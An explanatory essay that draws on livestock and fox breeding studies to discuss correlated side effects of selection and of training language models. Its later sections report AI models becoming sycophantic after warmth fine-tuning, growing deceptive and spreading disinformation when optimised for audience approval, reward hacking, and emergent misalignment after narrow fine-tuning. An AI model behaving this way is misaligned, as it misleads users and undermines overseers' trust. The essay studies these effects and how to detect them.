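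#### Appetite and breeding stock

In a long-running experiment, researchers selected chickens for high or low weight at eight weeks. When they damaged a part of the brain that controls hunger, the low-weight hens became obese, as expected, but the high-weight hens did not. Selection seems to have already disabled the mechanism that makes the heavier birds stop eating. When force-fed on their first day, low-weight chicks could take 150% more food than they ate by choice, while high-weight chicks could take no more. The heavier birds apparently eat until they are physically full.

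This appetite is useful in a bird that farmers slaughter at six weeks, but its parents have to live long enough to breed. Hens that become too heavy are less fertile, so farmers routinely limit the weight of breeding birds. In the same experiment, 17.1% of the eggs from high-weight hens were defective, for example with two yolks or no shell, compared with 2.4% from low-weight hens. Experiments that compare high-weight and low-weight lines exaggerate the harm from selecting for high weight if selecting for low weight brings improvements. A comparison with an unselected line avoids this problem.

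During a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys from a line selected for weight died, compared with 1.6% of an unselected control line. The heavier line also died at a higher rate when researchers deliberately exposed both lines to two other diseases. Male turkeys have become so heavy that they injure hens when they mate, and breeders now rely entirely on artificial insemination.

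Artificial insemination let breeders keep selecting for weight after males became too heavy to mate naturally. Misztal and Lourenco list other measures that offset side effects in chickens, including lighting schedules to control appetite, antibiotics for disease, extra males to replace those that died and new incubator settings for eggs that hatched poorly. Each measure keeps production going and makes the genetic decline harder to see.

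#### Has selection for health worked?

Misztal and Lourenco say that breeders turned to selecting on several traits once management could no longer make up for some of the declines. It's harder to establish whether broader selection has improved chickens' legs and hearts. The Alberta experiment included a bird from 2005, by which time such selection was practical, but it measured growth and organ size, not lameness or heart disease. The researchers still expected difficulties with bones and muscles, immune function and the care of breeding stock for the foreseeable future.

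A good test would raise birds from before and after the change together and compare their legs and hearts. Private companies own the breeding lines, so outsiders depend on them for birds and for much of the data. For example, Misztal and Lourenco mention declining disease resistance across livestock species, but describe this as an informal report from industry. The industry has little reason to invent bad news about its own animals, so such reports deserve attention. A company's claim that its birds have become healthier would need more support from independent sources.

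### Pigs

Pig breeders wanted more piglets to sell, so they selected sows that had large litters. Births are easy to count, but a farmer can only sell the piglets that survive. *Effective Selection for Lower Mortality in Organic Pigs* reports that the industry's focus on large litters and fast growth also raised the average number of dead piglets per litter. In organic and outdoor herds, between 18.5% and 39.9% of piglets die before weaning. The most common causes are stillbirth, crushing by the sow, and starvation or cold in piglets that were small at birth.

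*Welfare of pigs on farm* describes some of the problems with breeding sows for larger litters. Large litters typically contain more live piglets than the sow has working teats, and selection for litter size doesn't increase the number of teats as quickly. Birth weights also vary more in large litters, so the smallest piglets compete with much stronger siblings. Farmers can move piglets to other sows or rear them artificially, but artificial rearing causes its own welfare problems.

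Selecting for survival has a side effect too. *Evaluation of direct and maternal responses in reproduction traits* reports a selection experiment in which breeding for survival after birth raised the survival rate during nursing by 2.6 percentage points in second-generation sows, but reduced the number of piglets born by 0.68 per litter. If a sow previously had 14 piglets and 85% survived, she would have raised 11.9. With 13.3 piglets and a survival rate of 87.6%, she would raise about 11.7. Fewer piglets would die, but the farmer would have slightly fewer to sell.

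In this example, selecting for births alone or for the survival rate alone gives a breeder only part of what she wants. She could instead select for the number of piglets alive a few days after birth. A sow with 16 piglets and 4 deaths ranks above a sow with 14 piglets and 1 death on total births, but below her on survivors, with 12 against 13. Counting survivors gives each birth a weight of 1 and each death a weight of −1. If the breeder cares about the deaths themselves as well as the lost income, she can give deaths a larger negative weight. With a weight of −2, the first sow scores 8 and the second scores 12.

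This doesn't help much with harms that appear later in life. Rauw and colleagues cite an experiment in which 41.5% of boars selected for fast growth of lean meat had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of control boars. In another experiment, pigs selected for fast growth over five generations did not differ significantly from pigs selected for slow growth in the soundness of their front legs. The two experiments had different breeding goals, so growth alone may not be what weakens legs.

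### Traits that are hard to record

A breeder can give a trait a useful weight only if she has enough records of it. Van Marle-Köster and Visser note that breeding programmes have favoured traits that are easy to record, such as growth, over health and welfare. According to Misztal and Lourenco, cattle breeders have about one fertility record for every production record, pig breeders have about one for every 15, and breeders of egg-laying hens have about one for every 200.

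The imbalance in pigs arises because a litter of 15 piglets can provide 15 measurements of growth but only one count of deaths. Fertility and survival also tend to have low heritability, so each record is a weaker guide to an animal's genes. Misztal and Lourenco give an example with 1,000 sows per generation and 15 piglets per sow, in which the gain per generation is 0.65 standard deviations for growth and only 0.02 for the number of piglets born dead.

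These differences matter more now that breeders use *genomic selection*, which predicts an animal's merit from its DNA while it is still young. It speeds up progress on traits with plenty of data, but it can also speed up the decline of traits that conflict with them. Misztal and Lourenco collected informal industry reports of poorer survival in sows, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, and short teats and more calf deaths in dairy herds. These reports don't establish that genomic selection is the cause, but breeders can use them to decide which traits to start recording. Rauw and colleagues estimate that a change in a breeding programme takes five to ten years to alter the trend in commercial herds, so delay can prolong a decline.

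## Can training for one quality change an unrelated one?

Milk and fertility draw on the same energy, so it's easy to see how selecting for one could reduce the other. But geneticists in Siberia who bred foxes only for friendliness reported that white patches on the coat became more common, along with floppy ears and curled tails, though these traits have no obvious connection to friendliness. AI researchers have reported similar surprises in language models, including a loss of accuracy in models trained to be warm.

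### Belyaev's foxes

Many domestic animals have patchy coats, floppy ears or curly tails, which are rare in wild animals. Biologists call this set of traits the *domestication syndrome*. Dmitry Belyaev suspected that the traits were side effects of selection for tameness, and he started the fox experiment in 1959 to test this.

*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness. He began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a pup was a month old, an experimenter tested it monthly by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes, from those that fled or bit to those that whimpered for attention and licked people. In later years, the team usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept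 human contact brief, so that any lasting change in temperament would be genetic.

The foxes' temperament changed quickly. The friendliest grade included 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the foxes after 30 to 35 generations. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. Foxes with shorter legs and tails or misaligned jaws appeared after 15 to 20 generations. Popular accounts tend to leave out how rare these traits were. According to Trut, most occurred at rates between a few foxes per hundred and a few per ten thousand.

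Belyaev's explanation was a form of pleiotropy. He thought the genes behind fear and aggression act through hormones and brain chemistry, which also control the timing of an animal's development. After 12 generations, the foxes' blood levels of corticosteroids (stress hormones) were slightly more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. Pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in ordinary farm foxes.

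The white patches may also come from a change in timing. In foxes with a gene variant called Star, the cells that will make pigment reach parts of the skin about two days late, and Trut suggests that the delay may kill the cells. This evidence doesn't show that selection for tameness caused the delay.

### What the fur farms had already bred

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes' ancestors to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes in captivity since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur industry supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. The Canadian farmers had deliberately bred for white spotting, and their adult foxes occasionally had floppy ears. A photograph from 1922 shows a man holding one of the foxes in his arms. Genetic evidence in *Missing history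 of a modern domesticate* supports this history. Every lineage it found in farmed foxes came from North America, most of them probably from eastern Canada.

The experiment began with foxes that were already tamer than wild ones, as Trut notes. It therefore didn't turn wild foxes into dog-like ones, although people often claim it did, and Trut never said so herself. Still, *Human Social Evolution* describes most of the founders as fearful, aggressive or both when people approached, with only a few calmer animals.

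The Canadian history rules out the idea that selection for tameness created white patches from nothing, but it doesn't rule out a correlated response, because selection always works on variation that a population already has. A breeder who selects for milk can lower fertility only if some cows already carry genes for lower fertility. Zeder (2020) argued in *Straw Foxes* that finding signs of domestication in the founders can't be evidence that domestication doesn't produce such signs, according to the summary in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023).

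The more useful question is whether the traits became more common in foxes selected for tameness than in unselected farm foxes. Lord and colleagues collected the published frequencies.

| Trait | Selected for tameness | Unselected |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The evidence for floppy ears is very weak. The difference is six foxes in ten thousand, and the count covers pups whose ears were still floppy after three weeks. Many of them may have had upright ears as adults.

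Tails differ a lot more, possibly because foxes raise their tails when they are excited, and a friendly fox is excited to see people. If the tame foxes were only holding their tails differently, the curled tail is part of the friendliness that the team selected for. A study of the tail bones, or of tail position when nobody is around, could settle this.

#### Could the white patches be chance?

In a small population, traits can become more or less common by luck, because a few animals leave many descendants. This effect, called genetic drift, is stronger when fewer animals breed, and when one sex is scarce. Suppose 20 males and 100 females breed in each generation, which are invented numbers with an imbalance like the one in the experiment. The population then drifts as fast as one with 4 × 20 × 100 / (20 + 100), or about 67, animals split evenly between the sexes. Lord and colleagues argue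 that drift could explain even large differences between the selected and unselected foxes. A second line bred for tameness would have been a good check, but the experiment had only one.

Drift is still not a fully satisfying explanation for the white patches. Trut's team regularly brought in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, and those foxes would have pulled the frequency of the patches back towards the farms' level. Also, Belyaev, Ruvinsky and Trut (1981) analysed ten family groups in which the patches had appeared independently, and at least seven had variants of the same gene. If luck alone had made the patches common, they would more likely have spread from one or two families.

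Trut also rejects inbreeding as a cause, but one of her two arguments doesn't work. She says that the foxes' inbreeding coefficients were between 0.02 and 0.07, so a pup with an unusual trait had only a 2% to 7% chance of having acquired it through inbreeding. But the coefficient is the chance that an average pup inherited two copies of a gene from the same ancestor. That chance is much higher for a pup with a rare recessive trait, which shows only in animals with two copies of the variant. If 1% of all copies of the gene are the variant and the coefficient is 0.05, a pup has a 5 in 10,000 chance of getting two copies of the variant through inbreeding (0.05 × 0.01) and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting them without it (0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01). Inbreeding would then account for about 84% of the affected pups.

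Her other argument is better. She says that the founders can't have included hidden carriers, because one copy of the Star variant is enough to produce white patches. But Belyaev and colleagues had found that some foxes with the variant have no patches, so a few hidden carriers were possible. They also found that the variant was more likely to show in the pups of tame mothers, so patches could have become more common even if the variant hadn't. The mother's hormones during pregnancy might be responsible, or her genes might be.

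If genes for tameness also cause white patches, the tamest foxes in the selected population should have them most often. Checking this would be the best test, but Lord and colleagues found no such comparison for any of the traits. In rats bred for tameness, genetic mapping showed that white spots and tameness were inherited separately.

#### Skulls

Trut also reported narrower and lower skulls and shorter, wider snouts in the tame foxes. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, checked this with skulls from 30 tame foxes, 23 unselected farm foxes and 20 wild foxes from the region where the farmed population originated. They recorded the positions of 29 points on each skull and corrected for overall size, which the earlier work hadn't done.

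The tame and unselected foxes differed slightly in overall skull shape, but none of the six length and width measurements separated them clearly. Wild foxes differed in shape from either farmed group by about two and a half times as much. Relative to skull size, wild foxes had braincases about 7% wider than farmed foxes and snouts about 2% longer. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from life or breeding on fur farms rather than from Belyaev's selection. Some of it may not be genetic, since farmed foxes eat different food and most of the wild ones died more than a century ago.

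### What survives of the fox result

If selection for tameness reliably produces the other traits, they should also appear together in other domestic animals. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, objects that their criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, defend a short list of tameness, body size, brain size and colour. Even these don't always change in the same way or by the same amount. Domestic pigeons' brains are 7% smaller than those of their wild relatives, while domestic turkeys' are 35% smaller.

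In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply that many of the comparisons use the wrong wild animal. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which later turned out to be descendants of early domestic horses. The three researchers accept only tameness as a shared trait, which is part of what people mean by a domestic animal.

Johnsson and colleagues accept that selecting for behaviour also changes other traits, but they doubt that single genes with many effects (pleiotropy) are responsible. In chickens, the genes behind several domestication traits at first seemed to sit in the same places on the chromosomes. More generations of crossing gave recombination time to separate neighbouring genes, and these turned out to be different genes lying close together (linkage). A patient breeder could therefore have separated the traits.

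The traits might also change together without any genetic connection. Gleeson and Wilson argue that domestication changes breeding conditions in similar ways for many species. For example, males no longer have to fight for mates, and people provide food and keep predators away. Several traits could respond to these changes separately. A breeder who saw them change together could wrongly conclude that selecting for one had changed the others.

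The most secure results from the foxes are those clearly connected to fear. Selection made the foxes friendlier, lowered their stress hormones and delayed the onset of fear in pups. The tame foxes also matured about a month earlier, and some mated outside the normal season. Lord and colleagues point out that chronic stress limits breeding in captivity, so calmer foxes might breed more readily for that reason alone. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that researchers repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats and again saw changes in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry that they had not selected for. White patches are the best remaining candidate for a side effect with no obvious link to tameness, but nobody has established their cause.

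### Warmer answers and more errors

An AI developer can make identical copies of a model, train each copy differently and compare the results. This makes it far easier to tell a side effect from chance than it was in the fox experiment, which the team couldn't run again from the same 130 founders.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports an experiment that used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The models trained to be warm made more factual errors and became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user who was wrong.

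Warm answers might be vaguer or longer, or contain mistakes of their own, so the wording of the training examples matters a lot. The experimenters' instructions for making an answer warmer allowed very little except a change of tone. They required all facts, code and quotations to stay the same, kept the new answer from being much longer, and forbade emojis and new bullet points. The additions included sympathy for the user's situation, reassurance, contractions and a friendly "we". If the rewriting followed these instructions, the examples taught the models no new false facts.

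However, the instructions also called for acknowledging and validating the user's feelings, which could be a weak form of the second trait. Suppose a user writes that she feels awful and is glad she found some old antibiotics, because they will cure her cold. A good warm answer expresses sympathy and then explains that antibiotics don't work on colds. But a model trained on hundreds of answers that validate feelings may start to validate beliefs as well, since users often express both in the same sentence.

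Warmth and accuracy are more closely related than they seem. People who want to comfort somebody often avoid correcting them, and a model that learned from human writing has presumably seen this many times. Models trained on the same answers in a colder tone would be a useful comparison. If they made as many new errors as the warm models, the likely cause would be fine-tuning itself. If only the warm models got worse, the likely cause would be warmth.

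### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. As the models became better at winning approval, they also became more deceptive.

| Setting | Success | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
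| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The increase of 188.6% must be relative to the starting rate, so its importance depends on that rate. If 2% of posts contained disinformation at first, the rate would rise to about 6%; if 20% did, it would rise to about 58%.

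El and Zou found these increases even when they told the models to stay truthful. This isn't too surprising if the score didn't depend on following that instruction, since an untruthful post that won over the audience would then score higher than a truthful one that didn't.

Success and deception are also fairly obviously linked, since a seller who exaggerates can win customers from one who doesn't. Deception may therefore have directly improved the models' scores, as copying the user's guess did in the hint experiment. A researcher could check this by testing whether the audience preferred the deceptive pitches among several for the same product. If it did, the result is closer to reward hacking than to an unrelated side effect like the spotted coat. Otherwise, something else must have made the models less honest. The audiences were also simulated, so real customers might not fall for the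 same claims.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In the most surprising cases, known as *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave across many other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues drew attention to it in 2025, when they found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned reward hacking in coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways.

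Training for one quality can change an unrelated one partly because the training examples fit more than one lesson. A programmer who hides a security hole in a customer's software has written bad code and has also harmed somebody who trusted her. A model trained on thousands of such examples could learn to write that kind of code, or it could learn to harm the people it works for. Both lessons fit the examples equally well, but only the second would affect the model's advice about medicine or money. A researcher can tell them apart by keeping the code the same and changing the request, so that the customer asks for insecure code for a computer security class. If the second lesson was the problem, training on these new examples should cause much less harm elsewhere, because the code no longer betrays the customer.

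Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why some questions draw much worse answers than others after narrow fine-tuning. They recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network, while it read each test question and before it wrote anything. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be after it. This worked for both the instruction-following model and the earlier version that had only learned to predict text. So the pattern of damage seems to depend partly on something the model learned before any fine-tuning.

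The same result could arise if the predictor only recognised risky subjects. Activations contain information about a question's subject, and some subjects may leave more room for a bad answer. An answer about what to do with unlimited power can go wrong in more ways than one about boiling an egg. A stronger test would train the predictor on one narrow task and then use it to forecast the damage from a different one, because a predictor that only recognised risky subjects would forecast the same pattern for both.

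Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed activations on the training prompts and on the test questions, and found moderate to high similarity between the changes. We would expect this if fine-tuning adjusted something the model uses for both kinds of prompt. But fine-tuning of any kind might produce some of this similarity, so the result would be stronger evidence if harmless training produced less of it.

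A separate experiment tested whether changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of training steps at each stage, could avoid the damage in one narrow task. No strong run learned the task at least as well and stayed better aligned overall. This is some evidence of a real trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned, but developers could change many things besides the schedule.

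### Telling the explanations apart

An unexpected side effect can have several possible explanations. The table shows how researchers could test each one, using warmth and sycophancy as an example.

| Possible cause | What to try | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples contained some sycophancy | Remove every example that flatters or gives way to the user | Warmth still rises, sycophancy doesn't |
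| Warmth and sycophancy usually occur together in the text the model first learned from | Add examples that are warm but correct the user | Sycophancy falls, warmth stays |
| The model uses the same internal feature for both | Add the same examples | Sycophancy falls only if warmth falls too |
| Fine-tuning damages the model whatever the style | Train on equally many neutral answers | Sycophancy rises anyway |

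The second and third causes are easy to confuse, because a model may well come to use one feature for two traits as a result of seeing them together in its training text. The difference matters in practice, much as a breeder needs to distinguish linkage (separate genes that tend to be inherited together) from pleiotropy (one gene that affects several traits), since recombination can separate only linked traits. Training has no equivalent of recombination, but a developer can write examples of the missing combination of traits and add them to the training set. That should work well if the two traits are only associated, but badly if they depend on the same feature.

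#### Persona vectors

A more direct approach is to look for the traits inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method called *persona vectors*, which needs only a written description of a trait. The model produces some answers that display the trait and some that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without the trait)

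Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, without any retraining. A developer can also get a running indication of the trait by measuring how far the activations point along v, without changing them.

We can compare two such vectors by their angle, as with gradients. As a made-up example, suppose the vectors for warmth and sycophancy both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. If training moves the activations 2 units along the warmth vector, the reading for sycophancy rises by 1. Subtracting 1 unit of the sycophancy vector cancels that rise, but it also reduces the gain in warmth by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. At a cosine of 0.9, cancelling the rise in sycophancy would remove 81% of the gain in warmth.

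Developers could use these vectors before training much as a breeder uses a table of genetic covariances. A developer could run the planned training answers through the model and compare their sycophancy reading with that of the model's own answers to the same questions. If the training answers have a higher reading, training may increase sycophancy, and the developer could remove the worst examples before training.

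A successful forecast wouldn't show which explanation is right, since the reading might be high only because the examples contain flattery. A researcher could repeat the test with examples that human readers had checked and found free of flattery. If the reading was still high and the model still became sycophantic, a shared feature would be the better explanation. Steering gives more direct evidence. If adding the warmth vector to a copy of the model that never saw the fine-tuning examples makes it agree with more false statements, those examples can't be responsible.

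The butterfly experiments suggest another test, pushing the two traits in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions work that did something close to this with the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Researchers extracted a vector for each end of each dimension and found that they could control several traits at once by adding and subtracting the vectors. A developer could try the same with warmth and sycophancy, training one copy of a model to be warm and correct mistakes and another to be cold and accept them. If both copies learn their combination about as easily as other copies learn to be warm and sycophantic or cold and corrective, the traits are controlled separately, like the sizes of the eyespots.

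## Do the links between metrics survive being optimised?

A developer may find that warmth and sycophancy have separate controls in the model she tested, but more training may change how the two traits are related. Choosing options by the sum of two scores also changes the correlation between those scores among the options chosen, even when no neural networks or genes are involved.

### Keeping the top 10%

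Suppose each cow in a herd has a score for milk and a score for growth. The two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A breeder adds the two scores and keeps the 10% of cows with the highest totals. The correlation between milk and growth is 0 in the whole herd and about −0.71 among the cows she keeps.

To see why, consider the sum of each cow's scores and the difference between them. In the whole herd, both have a variance of 2. Every cow the breeder keeps has a sum above 1.81, and most are only a little above it, so the variance of the sum shrinks to 0.34. The difference is unrelated to the sum, so its variance stays at 2. For two scores that vary equally, the correlation is

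r = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

which gives (0.34 − 2) / (0.34 + 2) = −0.71. A cow with 2.5 for milk makes the cut even if her growth score is −0.6, while a cow with 0.5 for milk needs at least 1.31 for growth. Few cows are excellent at both, so most of those kept excel at one and are ordinary at the other.

If the scores start with a correlation of +0.5, their sum has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. Selection cuts the variance of the sum to 0.51, which changes the correlation to −0.33.

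| Correlation in the whole herd | Top 50% | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Selecting on one score has a milder effect than selecting on two. If the breeder keeps the top 10% for milk alone, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23 but stays positive. The effect on each pair is also milder when selection uses more than two scores. If the scores are unrelated and equally weighted, the correlation between any two among the top 10% is −0.26 with four scores and −0.09 with ten.

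No cow's scores changed, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that producing more milk reduces growth. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If a developer samples many answers and publishes only those with the highest total scores for helpfulness and safety, someone who studies the published answers may see a trade-off that the model doesn't have.

### The Bulmer effect

In cows, the changed correlation can partly pass to the next generation. Growth is the sum of the small effects of many genes, so among animals selected for fast growth, those with a helpful variant of one gene tend to have fewer helpful variants of others. This association reduces the genetic variance of growth. Geneticists call this the *Bulmer effect*, after Michael Bulmer, who described it in 1971. When a breeder selects on two traits together, the effect also lowers the genetic correlation between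 them.

Reproduction undoes part of this. In a randomly mating herd, half the genetic variance comes from differences between families. The other half comes from differences between full siblings, which arise because each parent passes on a random half of its genes. If each trait depends on many genes of small effect, selecting parents reduces only the variance between families.

If the scores in the example with unrelated scores are fully heritable, the sum has a variance of 0.17 + 1 = 1.17 among the calves, and the difference still has a variance of 2. The correlation is therefore −0.26 among the calves, compared with −0.71 among their parents. If the breeder selects equally hard in every generation, the correlation soon settles at about −0.29, because reproduction then removes as much of the association as selection adds. A correlation that starts at +0.5 settles at about +0.24. If she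 stops selecting, recombination gradually removes the remaining distortion. All these changes are smaller when heritability is lower.

*The long-term effects of genomic selection* simulated 50 generations and found that genetic variation fell, as did the number of relevant genes that still varied. Some of these losses are permanent, because recombination can't restore a variant that no animal carries any more. Wageningen University & Research's *The long term effects of genomic selection* describes research in which a broad index limited the loss by spreading selection pressure across the genome.

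### Pigs under genomic selection

Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, tracked genetic correlations in one commercial pig line from 2009 to 2018. They analysed about 150,000 growth records and more than 20,000 records for each of three reproductive traits, in overlapping periods of about three years. The breeding company wanted to increase the two growth traits, prolificacy (how many piglets a sow produces) and one measure of litter survival, and to reduce another survival measure. The article doesn't identify the traits more exactly.

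| Pair of traits | 2009–11, with DNA data | 2015–18, with DNA data | 2009–11, pedigree only | 2015–18, pedigree only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolificacy and growth A | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
| Prolificacy and growth B | −0.32 | −0.50 | −0.29 | −0.74 |
| Survival measure to increase, growth A | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.65 |
| Survival measure to increase, growth B | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
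| Survival measure to reduce, growth A | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Survival measure to reduce, growth B | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The first four correlations became clearly worse for the breeder, and the last two hardly changed. The estimates that use DNA are probably more accurate, because the company chose pigs partly by their DNA and a pedigree analysis misses that part of the selection. *Effects of selection and data truncation on estimates of genetic parameters* (Meyer, 2023) found in simulations that pedigree-only estimates can be badly biased when researchers leave out older records, as an analysis by periods does.

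A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so it can strengthen because the standard deviations shrink. Hidalgo and colleagues think this was the main cause. In the DNA-based estimates, the covariances of growth with prolificacy and with the first survival measure stayed about the same, while the genetic variance of growth fell. If that is right, a given pressure on growth lowered prolificacy by about as much as before but produced less growth. A breeder who pushed harder to keep up the old rate of gain would therefore lose more prolificacy. (The actual gains didn't slow, possibly because DNA data made selection more accurate.)

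The Bulmer effect probably explains only some of the change. The heritability of growth A fell from 35% to 17%, partly because its non-genetic variance rose. In the simulation in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (Misztal and Gowane, 2025), the heritability of a strongly selected trait fell much less, from 40% to 33% over six generations. The simulation in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* (Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar fall, from 35% to 30%. The link between production and fitness also worsened in both simulations, but the researchers had programmed it to, so this isn't evidence that selection worsens it.

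Misztal and Gowane suspect that fast changes in correlations come from how animals divide their energy. Thin dairy cows once tended to stay in the herd longer, because a thin cow was putting her feed into milk instead of fat. As yields rose, cows needed body fat to get through the middle of lactation, and the genetic correlation between thinness and length of productive life changed from positive to negative.

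Evidence from other populations is mixed. A study of meat chickens summarised by the American Society of Animal Science (2024) found falling heritabilities but no major change in genetic correlations. *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes* (Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues, 2023) found no overall decline in genetic variance over 23 years of selection on several traits. Among Australian Holsteins, the correlation between survival and milk yield fell from 0.45 in 1993–94 to −0.15 in 2009–10, according to work cited by Hidalgo and colleagues. Much of that period came before genomic selection was common, and changes in farm management may have contributed to the fall.

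The pig study is fairly good evidence that the correlations worsened in that line, but weaker evidence that genomic selection was responsible, because the company only began it in earnest around 2014 and there was no unselected line for comparison. Either way, breeders have reason to keep re-estimating G. Misztal and Lourenco (2024) warn in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection* that an index based on old estimates will be inaccurate and won't deliver the intended gains. They add that improvements in farm management, which used to hide some of the decline in fitness, haven't sped up along with selection.

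### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Besides the links between measures discussed so far, the link between a proxy and its goal can also weaken. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens. They analyse a single proxy and say only that several proxies follow similar dynamics, so the points below about multiple proxies extend their argument.

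The *regressional* variant comes from ordinary error. Cows with the highest first-year milk yields owe part of their lead to luck, so their genes are not as far above average as their yields. Using several proxies for the same goal reduces this problem because independent errors partly cancel. But when a breeder selects on the sum of proxies for two different goals, error in one proxy also slows progress on the other goal. Suppose the goals are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the breeder measures both perfectly, each improves by 0.71 for every standard deviation of selection on the sum. If one proxy has an added error with a variance of 3, the sum has a variance of 5 and each goal improves by only 1/√5, or 0.45.

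In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. The relationship may have always been curved but looked straight in the ordinary range, or it may change at some point, as when the wind becomes too strong for the instrument measuring it. Selecting on several proxies makes each one less extreme. Cows in the top 10% for one score average 1.75 standard deviations above the herd mean for that score, while cows in the top 10% for the sum of two unrelated scores average 1.24 above on each. But nobody may have seen that combination of values before. A breeder might know plenty about high-yielding cows and about fast-growing cows, but very little about cows that are both.

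The *causal* variant arises when somebody intervenes in the system instead of only choosing from it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores are correlated partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in every pupil, both scores rise, but the skill no longer explains why some pupils do better than others, so the correlation is likely to fall. This is a particular risk with several proxies, because an optimiser can raise them all through something they share that isn't the goal.

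The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. A farmer who sells breeding bulls might give the bulls' daughters extra feed during the year in which their milk counts. Under a weighted sum, he can inflate whichever measure is easiest. He has more work to do under separate thresholds, because he has to pass every one.

### The size of the largest errors

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can be serious if the error is occasionally enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to G. They ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the very highest M.

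The answer depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly larger values become rare. With a normal distribution, about 3 values in 100,000 are more than four standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in a quadrillion are more than eight above it. Under a *power law*, doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor. If the density falls as x to the power of −3.5, the chance of an error exceeding a given size drops to about a sixth each time that size doubles.

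| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the measure tracks it ever more closely |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Rises at first, but the measure eventually points the wrong way |

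El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful.

An error unrelated to the goal can make a higher score a *bad* sign. Suppose the breeder keeps only options that measure at least 10, the goal lies between 0 and 1, and the error follows the power law above. An option with a goal value of 1 qualifies only if its error is at least 9, and one with a goal value of 0 only if its error is at least 10. Under this power law, errors above any large threshold average five-thirds of it. Qualifying options with a goal value of 1 therefore measure 1 + 15 = 16 on average, while those with a goal value of 0 measure 16.7, so the worthless options she keeps score slightly higher on average.

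Selecting on a measure can backfire even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have thick tails, this can start once the selected fraction is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options. For a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%. With normal errors and the same correlation, the measure stays useful until selection keeps roughly one option in 50 billion. The 14% figure is only a rough guide, since in their own example with two power laws, harm began under much stricter selection than the rule predicts.

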